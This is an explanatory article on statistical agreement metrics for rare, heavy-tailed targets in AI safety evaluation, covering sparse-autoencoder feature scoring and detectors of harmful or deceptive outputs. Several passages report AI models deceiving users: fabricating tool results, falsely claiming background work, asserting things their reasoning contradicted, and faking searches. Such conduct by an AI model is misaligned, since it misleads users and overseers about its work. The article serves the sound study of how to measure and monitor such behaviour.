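# Choosing agreement metrics for rare and heavy-tailed targets in AI safety evaluation

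## What does it mean for a safety target to be rare and heavy-tailed?

An agreement metric is a number that summarises how closely a set of predictions matches the observed values, which statisticians call the target. Correlation and the percentage of correct answers are both agreement metrics. AI safety researchers often use such metrics, for example to check whether a detector of harmful text works or whether an automated grader agrees with human reviewers.

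In much of AI safety evaluation, the target is zero, or "no", in almost every case. Metrics that rise and fall together on balanced data can diverge when events are this rare, and some stay high even for useless predictions. Weather forecasters and doctors who screen for uncommon diseases know this problem. How much the metrics diverge depends on how rare the event is and on whether a few very large values dominate the target.

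### Three targets

One target comes from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token by a long list of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network whose encoder converts this list into one number for each entry in a large dictionary, and whose decoder rebuilds the original list from those numbers (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, *SynthSAEBench*, 2026). Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the numbers sparse, meaning mostly zero, either through a penalty or by allowing only the largest few to be nonzero. Researchers call the dictionary entries features, and a feature fires on a token when its number is above zero.

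Ideally, a feature stands for something a person can name, such as phrases about age. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes a common way to test an explanation of what a feature stands for. A second model reads the explanation and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The target is the list of real activations, almost all of which are zero.

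A typical feature fires on roughly one token in a thousand. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark with 205 hand-picked features, classes a feature from Gemma Scope (a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 model) as low-density if it fires on fewer than 0.1% of tokens and high-density if it fires on more than 0.5%. For Llama Scope, a comparable set for Meta's Llama model, it adjusts these thresholds for the size of the SAE, to 0.012% and 0.061%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, built to resemble real models, has 16,384 features with about 34 active at a time, so the average feature is active about 0.2% of the time.

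Features vary widely around the average firing frequency. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that firing frequency follows a Zipf curve, with a few common features and many progressively rarer ones. At the rare end, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counted a feature as dead during training if it did not fire for about ten million tokens. Other features are not sparse at all. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists several that fire on more than 90% of tokens, including one with a label about climate change that fires on 96%, far more than the share of text on that topic.

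Harmful outputs are the second kind of target, and the best figures on them come from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and had another model grade the final reply in each. Rates of disallowed content ranged by category from 3.7 per 100,000 replies for unsafe help with self-harm to 110.2 for sexual content. Worse failures may be much rarer. The paper gives a hypothetical catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss.

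An event that is unlikely on any single query can still happen often. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query will produce one harmful output a day on average if it receives a million queries a day. They also found that many requests a model handles safely once will yield a harmful output if repeated thousands of times. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts replies, conversations, or requests that ever produced a harmful output.

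The third target is deception. In 8.3 of every 100,000 replies in the GPT-5.4 data, the model falsely told users that it was working in the background. It misstated or invented tool results in 206.8 per 100,000, and in 322.3 per 100,000 it presented something as true although its written reasoning indicated otherwise. The last rate is about one in 310 replies, which is still uncommon but frequent enough to find.

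Deception rates can be much higher in tests built to provoke it. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday office and shopping tasks under pressures such as a notice from an authority or a broken file, and the share of judged runs that were deceptive ranged from 0% to 24.8%. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software work, reported overall rates of 49.88% where engineering requirements conflicted and 64.29% where the user asked for help with a plainly deceptive aim. These figures count whole runs or chosen tasks, so one cannot simply divide them by the rate in ordinary replies, but the gap is real and the tests are designed to produce it. In its documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI states that error rates on its deliberately difficult test conversations do not represent average production traffic. A detector tuned on such a test will encounter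 deception in a far smaller share of cases once it is in use.

### Sparse is not the same as heavy-tailed

A target is sparse when nearly all its values are zero. It is heavy-tailed when a few of its largest values account for much of its total or variance. People often conflate the two, partly because every sparse target is heavy-tailed on a loose reading, since its few non-zero values make up the whole total. The distinction becomes useful when one considers how unequal only the non-zero values are.

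Suppose a feature fires on 20 of 10,000 tokens. If all 20 activations equal 1, the target is rare but not heavy-tailed. If 19 of them equal 1 and the last equals 100, the target is also heavy-tailed, because one token holds 84% of the total activation and 99.8% of the sum of squares. A prediction that is exact on that token and zero everywhere else has 99.8% less squared error than an all-zero prediction, but it misses 19 of the 20 firings.

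Something close to this happens in real SAEs. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports features whose activation at the start of a text can be orders of magnitude above their activation on ordinary tokens. Activation can also be concentrated, to a milder degree, in a few vocabulary items. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that a feature's 30 strongest vocabulary items accounted for more than half of its total activation in 30% to 78% of the top-ranked features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A prediction can therefore score well on such features by getting a short list of words right. This concentration does not prove a heavy tail, however, since 30 common words can each contribute many moderate values.

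Activation is also spread unevenly across features. In the median SAE that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examined, 3.3% of the features carried half of the total activation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the features which reappear when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start had a heavier tail of high average magnitudes than those that do not. A metric that pools many features into one number therefore mostly reflects the strong ones.

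A target can be heavy-tailed without being sparse. In some models, for example, a few massive values dominate the raw activations that an SAE has to reconstruct. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that accurate reconstruction of the dominant direction can hide substantial error in everything else. Harmful and deceptive outputs are sparse, but they are not heavy-tailed when the label is yes or no, because every event counts the same. If a grader scored them by severity or by money lost, a few disasters could dominate that target too.

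### The two-by-two table

Most detectors give each case a score, and someone then picks a threshold at or above which cases count as flagged. For example, Angell and colleagues used a judge that gives each output one of five scores between 0 and 1, and they counted outputs scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful. Once the threshold is set, each case falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is an event and whether the detector flags it.

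Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 sessions of an AI system, and 100 of them are events, such as sessions in which the system deceived its user. The monitor flags 90% of the events and 1% of the non-events.

| | Event | Non-event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate (π) is the share of all cases that are events, 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001. Recall is the share of events that the monitor flags, 90/100 = 0.90. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-events that it flags, 9,999/999,900 = 0.01. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are events, 90/10,089 = 0.0089. A reviewer who opens a flagged session at random has less than a 1% chance of finding deception in it. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor gets right, is 0.98999, which is lower than the 0.9999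 of a monitor that never flags anything.

Nothing has gone wrong in the arithmetic. Recall and FPR each look at one column of the table, so the base rate does not enter them, whereas precision runs along the top row and mixes the two columns. To see how, take N cases. There are πN events, and the monitor flags recall × πN of them. There are (1−π)N non-events, and it flags FPR × (1−π)N. Divide the correct flags by all flags, and N cancels:

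precision = π·recall / (π·recall + (1−π)·FPR)

This is Bayes' rule, with the base rate as the prior probability of an event and precision as its probability after a flag. The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged case is an event equal the odds before the flag, π/(1−π), times recall/FPR. For the monitor above, a flag multiplies the odds by 90, which raises them from 1/9,999 to only about 1/111. For half the flags to be correct with recall unchanged, the FPR would have to fall from 0.01 to about 0.00009.

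In the next table, recall stays at 0.90 and FPR at 0.01, and only the base rate varies, across the rates given earlier. We assume the monitor judges the same unit that each source counts (a reply, a run or a test task).

| Setting | Base rate | Precision | False alarms per event caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks with conflicting requirements | 49.88% | 0.989 | 0.01 |
| Most deceptive model under pressure | 24.84% | 0.967 | 0.03 |
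| Fabricated facts, GPT-5.4 in production | 0.3223% | 0.225 | 3.4 |
| The example monitor | 0.01% | 0.0089 | 111 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm, GPT-5.4 in production | 0.0037% | 0.0033 | 300 |
| One harmful output in a million | 0.0001% | 0.00009 | 11,111 |

A precision of 0.989 from the software test would be accurate for that test but almost useless for predicting precision in production. Recall and FPR carry over better, but only if events and non-events in production resemble those in the test. They may not, because deception that a researcher provokes may well be easier to spot than deception that arises on its own.

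### What the metric is for

Whether the example monitor is good depends on what someone wants from it. A researcher may want to compare methods, an operator may want to decide whether to deploy one, and an auditor may want to estimate how often something happens.

A comparison of methods depends only on their order. A metric that doesn't depend on the base rate is useful here because two teams can compare results from different test sets. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random event gets a higher score than a random non-event, has this property. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect false claims by an agent. It reached an AUROC of 0.979, which is strong for a research comparison, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of the neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%).

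The operator needs to know that second figure, the number of flags at the chosen threshold, the base rate in actual use, and what happens after a flag. The example monitor sends people 10,089 sessions to read, of which 90 matter. That may be acceptable if the next step is a quick automatic check, but it is indefensible if the next step is suspending the account. The operator cannot tell from the scores alone which case applies.

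An auditor cannot estimate the rate of deception just by counting flags. The example monitor flags 1.01% of sessions when the true rate is 0.01%, a hundredfold overestimate. Computing (share flagged − FPR) / (recall − FPR) recovers the true rate of 0.0001, but a small error in the assumed FPR can make the result badly wrong. If the real FPR is 0.0101 and the auditor assumes 0.0100, the estimate is 212 events per million instead of 100. Published production rates depend on graders in the same way. The self-harm grader for GPT-5.4 flagged 3.7 replies in 100,000, so its FPR cannot be much above that, but an FPR of 2 in 100,000 would make more than half of its flags false.

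Estimates of a rate also need their own measure of error. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates before looking at the production results, by letting it answer conversations from an earlier model's users. For fabricated facts, they predicted 127.2 per 100,000 and observed 322.3. For calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, they predicted 1.7 and observed 35.2. The forecast for fabricated facts has the larger absolute error (195 against 34 per 100,000), but the forecast for calculator hacking is off by a larger factor (21 against 2.5). Williams and colleagues mostly report the factor because, they argue, large multiplicative errors are what materially change the expected amount of harm. The choice of measure can also depend on whether it is worse to guess too low or too high. Parulekar and Liu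 (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the ranking of methods for estimating very small probabilities changed with the relative penalty for each.

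## What do correlation coefficients measure when most values are zero?

A correlation coefficient condenses the agreement between two lists of numbers into one figure between −1 and 1. Pearson's coefficient, r, works with deviations from the mean. For a prediction x and a target y, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Cosine similarity uses the formula for r without subtracting the means: Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²). Spearman's coefficient replaces each value with its rank in its own list, then computes r on the ranks. Tied values normally share their average rank. Kendall's coefficient compares cases two at a time. A pair is concordant if the case with the higher x also has the higher y, and discordant if it has the lower y. The common version, tau-b, is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by √(pairs that differ in x × pairs that differ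 in y).

On dense, roughly normal data, these coefficients usually give similar results. Suppose instead that a feature's activation is 50 on one token, 1 on nine tokens and 0 on the other 990. The table compares three predictions of these activations. "Largest only" predicts the 50 and 0 everywhere else. "Nine small" predicts the nine 1s and 0 everywhere else. "All ten" predicts the same nonzero value for all ten active tokens and 0 everywhere else. The last column shows the phi coefficient, which is Pearson's r calculated after converting the actual and predicted activations to yes/no values (active or inactive).

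| Prediction | Pearson | Cosine | Spearman | Tau-b | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest only | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.315 |
| Nine small | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| All ten | 0.371 | 0.372 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Pearson and cosine put "Largest only" far ahead, although it misses nine of the ten activations. The rank coefficients put it last.

### Pearson's coefficient follows the largest values

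The correlation is 0.998 because it depends on squared deviations from the mean. The mean activation is 0.059, so the token with the largest activation has a squared deviation of 49.941², or about 2,494. The nine small activations together contribute about 8, and the 990 zeros about 3. That one token accounts for 99.5% of the variance, so if a prediction gets it right, missing the nine small activations barely lowers the correlation.

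If a prediction is exact on some tokens and zero on the rest, its cosine similarity with the target is the square root of those tokens' share of the target's sum of squares. Here the similarity is √(2,500/2,509) = 0.998. Pearson's r is almost the same because the means are close to zero.

The heavy tail, not sparsity alone, explains why "Largest only" gets r = 0.998. If all ten activations equalled 1, it would find only one of them and get r = 0.315. The heavy tail also makes the higher figure fragile, because it depends on one token. A bootstrap, which redraws 1,000 tokens with replacement to estimate the uncertainty, leaves out the largest token 37% of the time. The prediction is then constant and r is undefined.

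Less extreme data show the same instability. De Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, drew samples from two exponentially distributed variables with a true correlation of 0.4. The standard deviation of Pearson's coefficient was 13.5% larger than that of Spearman's with 18 cases and 27.3% larger with 1,000. They also added a single stray point to a sample of 200 in which Pearson's r was 0.231. Depending on the point's position, Pearson's r then ranged from 0.100 to 0.312, while Spearman's coefficient stayed between 0.204 and 0.233.

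If the tail is heavy enough for the variance to be infinite, Pearson's r may not converge to a constant as the sample grows. *Degree-degree dependencies in random graphs with heavy-tailed degrees* (van der Hofstad and Litvak, 2012) proves this for variables that are sums of shared heavy-tailed components. Suppose x = a and y = a + b, where a and b are independent, non-negative and have infinite variance. In a large sample, r is close to √(A/(A + B)), where A and B are the sums of squares of a and b. Each sum depends mostly on its few largest draws, so r may be near 1 if the largest draw is an a and near 0 if it is a b. Two very large samples from the same distribution can therefore give quite different values of r, whereas Spearman's coefficient converges to a constant.

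They also proved that for non-negative data with infinite variance, r never converges to a negative number, even if high x always goes with low y. Only the product of the two means can make the numerator negative, and it grows more slowly than the sums of squares in the denominator. This problem can't be detected from a sample, because any finite sample has a finite variance and an r between −1 and 1. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes the same point about distributions with infinite covariance, where the correlation exists but is too noisy to be informative. A model's activations are bounded in practice, so their variance is finite, but a sample in which one token accounts for 99.5% of the variance behaves much as the theorem describes.

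Pearson's coefficient can also be low when two variables determine each other exactly and always rise together. For example, let z be a standard normal variable, x = e^z and y = e^(4z). Spearman's coefficient for x and y is 1, but the true Pearson correlation is 0.014. This is why *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 2002) calls linear correlation a natural measure for elliptical distributions, such as the normal, whose contours of equal density are ellipses. The distributions of sparse non-negative activations are far from elliptical.

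Another weakness of cosine similarity is that it changes when the same constant is added to every activation. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that Pearson's r is the cosine after subtracting each list's mean, so the two agree when the means are near zero. Suppose ten of 1,000 activations equal 2 and the rest equal 1. A prediction that marks exactly the right ten tokens has a cosine of 0.197, while one that predicts the same value for every token has a cosine of 0.995. Pearson's r is 1 for the correct prediction and undefined for the constant one. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in an image model, cosine's score for picking out the correct descriptions fell from 0.90 to 0.04 in their table (their text reports an even larger fall), while Pearson's score did not change.

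### Spearman's coefficient depends on how the zeros are stored

Converting values to ranks removes the influence of the 50, since the largest value is only one rank above the next. *Anti-Robust and Tonsured Statistics* (2011) transforms two normal series with a correlation of 0.61 into skewed ones, and finds that the Pearson correlation changes with the skewness while the rank correlation stays the same. With sparse targets, however, the rank correlation depends heavily on how the inactive cases are ranked.

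An SAE feature is exactly zero on inactive tokens, but probe scores and, in many models, the activations of ordinary neurons rarely are. Suppose the inactive cases have small, distinct, meaningless values, such as 0.0013 and 0.0021. Let a share p of cases be active, and let the prediction be a yes/no label that correctly identifies every case as active or inactive.

Divide the target's ranks by the number of cases, so that they spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their mean is 1/2 and their variance is 1/12. The label equals 1 for the top share p of cases, so its variance is p(1 − p). The active cases have an average rank of 1 − p/2, which makes the covariance

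p(1 − p/2) − p/2 = p(1 − p)/2

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

[p(1 − p)/2] / √( p(1 − p)/12 ) = √(3p(1 − p))

When a fraction p = 0.001 of cases are active, a binary label that marks exactly those cases has a Spearman correlation of 0.055 with the underlying values, and no label with the same number of positives can do better. Even at p = 0.5 the maximum is only 0.87. The label has two ranks, so it cannot match the order of the inactive cases, which differ only by noise and make up 99.9% of the data at p = 0.001. Such noise barely affects Pearson's r. If active cases equal 1 and inactive ones are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, the same label has r = 0.996 at p = 0.001.

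The ceiling also applies when the target is yes/no and the prediction is a continuous score. Spearman's coefficient then equals (2·AUROC − 1)·√(3p(1 − p)), where p is the base rate. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on events with p = 0.001 therefore has a Spearman correlation of only 0.049. Anyone who doesn't know the ceiling would think the detector had failed.

If the inactive cases are exact ties at zero and share their average rank, the variance of the target's ranks shrinks from 1/12 to (1 − (1 − p)³)/12, because nearly all the ranks are equal. A perfect label then has a Spearman coefficient of √(3p(1 − p)/(1 − (1 − p)³)), which is 0.9999998 at p = 0.001. In general, Spearman's coefficient is close to the phi coefficient of active against inactive, as the table above shows. If both lists contain only two values, the two coefficients are equal.

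The same label on the same feature can thus score 0.055 or 1.000, depending on whether someone rounded the small values to zero. Rounding is right if those values are noise, but if they carry information, a yes/no label cannot capture it.

Software can give a third value, depending on how it breaks ties. Van der Hofstad and Litvak broke ties at random by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to each whole-number value. With this method, a perfect label at p = 0.001 scores only about 0.003, because the zeros are in random order in both lists. Breaking ties by position in the file is worse, because it puts all the tokens in an all-zero prediction, and nearly all those in the target, in file order. If the active tokens fall at random positions in a long text, this prediction contains no information but has a coefficient of about 1 − 2p, or 0.998.

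The handling of ties may have affected published results. In a simulation with yes/no activations at a frequency of 0.001, Oikarinen and colleagues found that deleting half of a correct explanation's labels lowered the Pearson score by 0.147 but the Spearman score by only 0.0006. Both scores would have fallen equally if tied values had been given their average rank, which suggests that their code did not do this.

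### Kendall's tau and zero-inflated data

Tau-b follows the same pattern. When a yes/no label perfectly separates high values from low ones and those values are all distinct, tau-b is at most √(2p(1 − p)), or 0.045 at p = 0.001. When both variables are yes/no and ties are exact, tau-b equals phi.

Statisticians call data with an excess of zeros zero-inflated, and some of them prefer to treat the zeros separately. Perrone, van den Heuvel and Zhan (2022), in *Kendall's tau estimator for bivariate zero-inflated count data*, build on a formula that Pimentel and colleagues published in 2015:

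τ = p₁₁²·τ₁₁ + 2(p₀₀p₁₁ − p₀₁p₁₀) + 2p₁₁[ p₁₀(1 − 2p₁\*) + p₀₁(1 − 2p₂\*) ]

Here p₁₁ is the share of cases in which both variables are positive, p₀₀ the share in which both are zero, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ the shares in which only x or only y is positive. τ₁₁ is Kendall's coefficient among the cases where both are positive, and its term measures agreement about strength. The middle term measures whether the two variables tend to be positive together, and its bracket is the covariance of their yes/no versions. The last term covers cases where only one variable is positive. p₁\* is the chance that a positive x from a case where y is zero is larger than one from a case where y is positive, and p₂\* is the same with the roles swapped. The last term is positive if values tend to be weaker when only one variable is positive than when both are. Perrone and colleagues add a correction for count data, where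 positive values can also be tied.

This coefficient cannot reach 1 when the data contain zeros. Denuit and Mesfioui (2017) proved that when no positive values are tied, its maximum is 1 minus the square of the larger of the two lists' shares of zeros. At 99.9% zeros, the maximum is 0.002. According to *Monotonic Association on Zero-Inflated Data*, the CRAN documentation of an R package for the method, a list with zeros may score below 1 even against itself.

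Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data*, do the same for Spearman's coefficient. In the continuous case, its maximum is 1 minus the cube of the larger share of zeros. They applied their method to data on 40,284 Spanish insurance customers, of whom 94% had made no motor claim and 91% no homeowner claim. The correlation between the two claim counts was 0.0031, and the highest possible value was about 0.17. The association is a little stronger relative to that maximum, but still tiny. In one of their simulations, with 80% extra zeros in each variable, an average estimate of 0.35 was close to the maximum of 0.40.

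In simulations by Perrone and colleagues, tau-b performed so poorly in every setting that they left it out of their results. However, they judged each estimator by how close it came to the difference between concordant and discordant pairs as a share of all pairs. Tau-b estimates a different quantity because it divides by the number of untied pairs, which is smaller. This is an advantage for comparing SAE features. If the divisor is all pairs, a feature that fires on 1% of tokens can score at most 0.02, and one that fires on 0.1% can score at most 0.002. Anyone who uses the zero-inflated versions should report the maximum next to the value.

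### Phi falls as events become rarer

Since the rank coefficients come close to phi when zeros are tied, phi's own behaviour matters. Let π be the base rate and q the share of all cases that the detector flags. A share π·recall of all cases are both events and flagged, so the covariance of the two yes/no variables is π·recall − πq. Next, q = π·recall + (1 − π)·FPR, and therefore recall − q = (1 − π)(recall − FPR). The covariance is then π(1 − π)(recall − FPR). The standard deviations are √(π(1 − π)) and √(q(1 − q)), so

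phi = (recall − FPR) · √( π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)) )

With recall at 0.90 and FPR at 0.01, as for the example monitor, only the square root changes with the base rate.

| Base rate | Share flagged | Phi | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 0.894 | 0.989 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 0.894 | 0.909 |
| 1% | 1.89% | 0.650 | 0.476 |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 0.271 | 0.083 |
| 0.01% (the example monitor) | 1.01% | 0.089 | 0.0089 |
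| 0.0001% | 1.00% | 0.0089 | 0.00009 |

As the base rate π falls, phi hardly changes until events are about as rare as false alarms. Below that point, the flagged share q stays near the FPR while π keeps shrinking, so phi falls in proportion to √π. Each tenfold drop in π then divides phi by about 3.2 and precision by about 10. This happens because phi is close to √(precision × recall) when almost all cases are unflagged non-events. On yes/no data, √(precision × recall) is exactly the cosine similarity.

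Phi also has a ceiling. If a detector flags more cases than there are events, its phi can be at most √( π(1 − q) / (q(1 − π)) ), where π is the base rate and q is the fraction of cases flagged. It reaches this maximum when it catches every event. For the example monitor, which flags 10,089 sessions when only 100 are events, the maximum is 0.099. The monitor's phi of 0.089 is 90% of that, so it could score much higher only by flagging fewer sessions. Because phi depends on both the number of flags and the base rate, it is informative for an operator whose reviewers must read the flags, but a poor basis for comparing detectors tested on sets with different base rates.

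### What to do about it

A common response to heavy tails is to take logarithms before computing Pearson's r. Since log 0 is undefined, people add a constant first, and the choice of constant can change which explanation scores higher. In the example with 1,000 tokens, replacing each activation y by log(1 + y) gives "Largest only" a correlation of 0.88 and "Nine small" 0.46. Using log(1 + 100y), which for r is equivalent to adding 0.01 instead of 1, gives 0.52 and 0.85. A smaller constant makes the step from 0 to 1 larger relative to the step from 1 to 50, which brings r closer to phi. A log transform is reasonable if the researcher can justify the constant, for example as the smallest activation that affects the model's output, and fixes it before seeing the scores.

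Top-weighted rank measures give more weight to agreement among the highest values. The simplest is the share of the k tokens with the highest predictions that are also among the k with the highest activations. Rank-biased overlap averages this share over all depths k, with weights that shrink geometrically as k grows. The main advantage of both measures is that they avoid the long block of zeros, but the depth has to match the question. At k = 1, the overlap is 1 for "Largest only" and 0 for "Nine small". At k = 10, with ties broken at random, the expected overlap is about 0.11 for "Largest only" and 0.90 for "Nine small".

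Tail-dependence coefficients come from the study of extreme risks. Of the cases in which x is above its own u-quantile, for a level u such as 0.99, some share also have y above its u-quantile. The coefficient is the limit of that share as u approaches 1. It suits questions about whether two things reach extremes together, for instance whether two monitors both give their highest scores to the worst outputs. The limit is hard to estimate because fewer cases remain as u rises. It can also be misleading. For two normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, it is zero, even though they exceed any given high level together far more often than they would by chance. The share at a fixed level is easier to interpret. If events make up the top 0.1% of cases, the share at u = 0.999 is the recall of a detector that flags 0.1% of cases.

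For sparse activations, it is usually most useful to score separately whether a feature fires and how strongly it fires. The first score can use precision and recall, or phi, and the second uses only tokens on which the feature is active. The zero-inflated formulas already contain this split, but they add the parts together, which hides the strength score. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, with a different strength on each, and a prediction picks exactly the right tokens but ranks their strengths in reverse order. Spearman's coefficient over all tokens is 0.9999993. Separate scoring gives a phi of 1 for firing and a Spearman's coefficient of −1 for strength.

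Removing the zeros also simplifies the log transform, since positive values need no added constant. Pearson's r on raw strengths remains a bad choice because a single activation of 50 among nine 1s still dominates it.

Evaluators still have to decide which active tokens to include. Arends and colleagues compute their strength term from cases where both variables are positive. Applying that rule to a prediction leaves out every missed activation, so a prediction that finds only the two strongest tokens could get a perfect strength score from two points. Including all tokens on which the feature truly fires avoids this, but it penalises misses in both scores. In either case, the number of tokens belongs next to the score. If predicted and real strengths are unrelated, Spearman's coefficient on n tokens has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.33 for ten active tokens. For a feature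 that fires on one token in a thousand, reducing this to 0.10 takes about 100,000 tokens of text.

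## Which scores can tell a good explanation of a sparse feature from a bad one?

Researchers score an explanation of a feature by having a person or a second model predict activations from it, then comparing the predictions with the real activations. An explanation can be too broad or too narrow, and a useful score has to fall in both cases. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" covers every firing, but also many tokens on which the feature is inactive, so it has high recall and low precision. The explanation "stop after don't" has high precision but misses the firings after "won't".

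### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The standard method in 2023 was simulation scoring. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the neurons of GPT-2, which are the model's own units rather than features extracted by an SAE. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), GPT-4 saw the 20 texts, out of 50,000, on which a neuron was most active, and wrote an explanation. GPT-4 also served as the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activations from the explanation, and the score was usually the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations. According to OpenAI's announcement of the GPT-2 study, the team explained all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

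Simulation is expensive because the simulator has to predict a value for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced cheaper methods in which a model only answers yes/no questions. In detection, the model reads the explanation and decides whether a whole text makes the feature fire. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens in each text, and the model decides whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature fires. With 100 texts per feature and an open Llama model as the judge, they estimated the cost for 100,000 features at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 explanations. Fuzzing had a higher Spearman correlation with the ratings than simulation did (0.69 versus 0.60), and detection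 had about the same correlation as simulation (0.59).

Paulo and colleagues justify the yes/no questions by arguing that SAE features are so sparse that a yes/no prediction could capture most of their variance. This is true only if the nonzero activations are similar in size. In the previous section's example, with one activation of 50 and nine of 1, a perfect yes/no prediction has a Pearson correlation of 0.371 and so captures only 14% of the variance. Yes/no scoring is still sensible, but it only tests whether the explanation identifies where the feature fires.

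### One feature, several verdicts

Suppose a feature fires on 10 of 1,000 tokens. An explanation that is too broad covers those 10 and 10 others. One that is too narrow covers 5 of the 10 and nothing else. An empty explanation predicts that the feature never fires.

| Metric | Too broad | Too narrow | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
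| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Phi | 0.70 | 0.71 | undefined |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Half of the tokens that the too-broad explanation covers are false alarms, yet its AUROC is almost perfect. Its accuracy is also high, but no higher than the empty explanation's. Both metrics divide the ten false alarms by a large number of tokens. For accuracy, that number is all 1,000 tokens. With yes/no predictions, AUROC is the average of recall and 1 − FPR, and the FPR is only 10/990. Precision divides the same ten false alarms by the 20 tokens that the explanation covers.

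The gap between AUROC and precision widens as the feature becomes rarer. If the feature fired on 10 of 100,000 tokens and the explanation again covered those 10 and 10 others, AUROC would be 0.99995 while precision would still be 0.50. Phi and F1 would also hardly change, because they depend mostly on the tokens that the feature fires on or the explanation covers.

### Eighteen metrics and two tests

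Oikarinen and colleagues used the two kinds of error to test 18 metrics, drawn from 19 earlier studies and from standard statistics. Each test starts from the correct labels for a concept, which mark the inputs where the concept is present. The missing-labels test imitates an explanation that is too narrow by deleting each positive label with probability one half. The extra-labels test imitates one that is too broad by adding positive labels at random until there are twice as many. The too-broad explanation in the worked example is therefore what the extra-labels test produces for a feature that fires 1% of the time.

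After every metric was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a score counted as falling if it dropped by more than 0.001. For a metric to pass, its score had to fall for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones. The real units came from image models that classify objects, scenes and birds, and from the output layers of two GPT-2 models. The simulated units fired exactly when their concept was present, at frequencies from 49.9% down to 0.01%.

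The first two columns of numbers below give the share of real units for which the score fell, averaged over eight settings. The last column comes from a separate experiment on units whose correct explanation is known. In that column, 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass | 0.88 |
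| Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail | 0.72 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail | 0.67 |
| Spearman | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fail | 0.09 |

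Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs on which the explanation and the unit are both positive, divided by the number on which at least one is. It ranks explanations in the same order as F1, because F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and 1 − FPR. Of the seven metrics not in the table, two gave inconclusive results and five failed. The five that failed include versions of AUROC and balanced accuracy that treat the explanation as the truth and the unit as the prediction.

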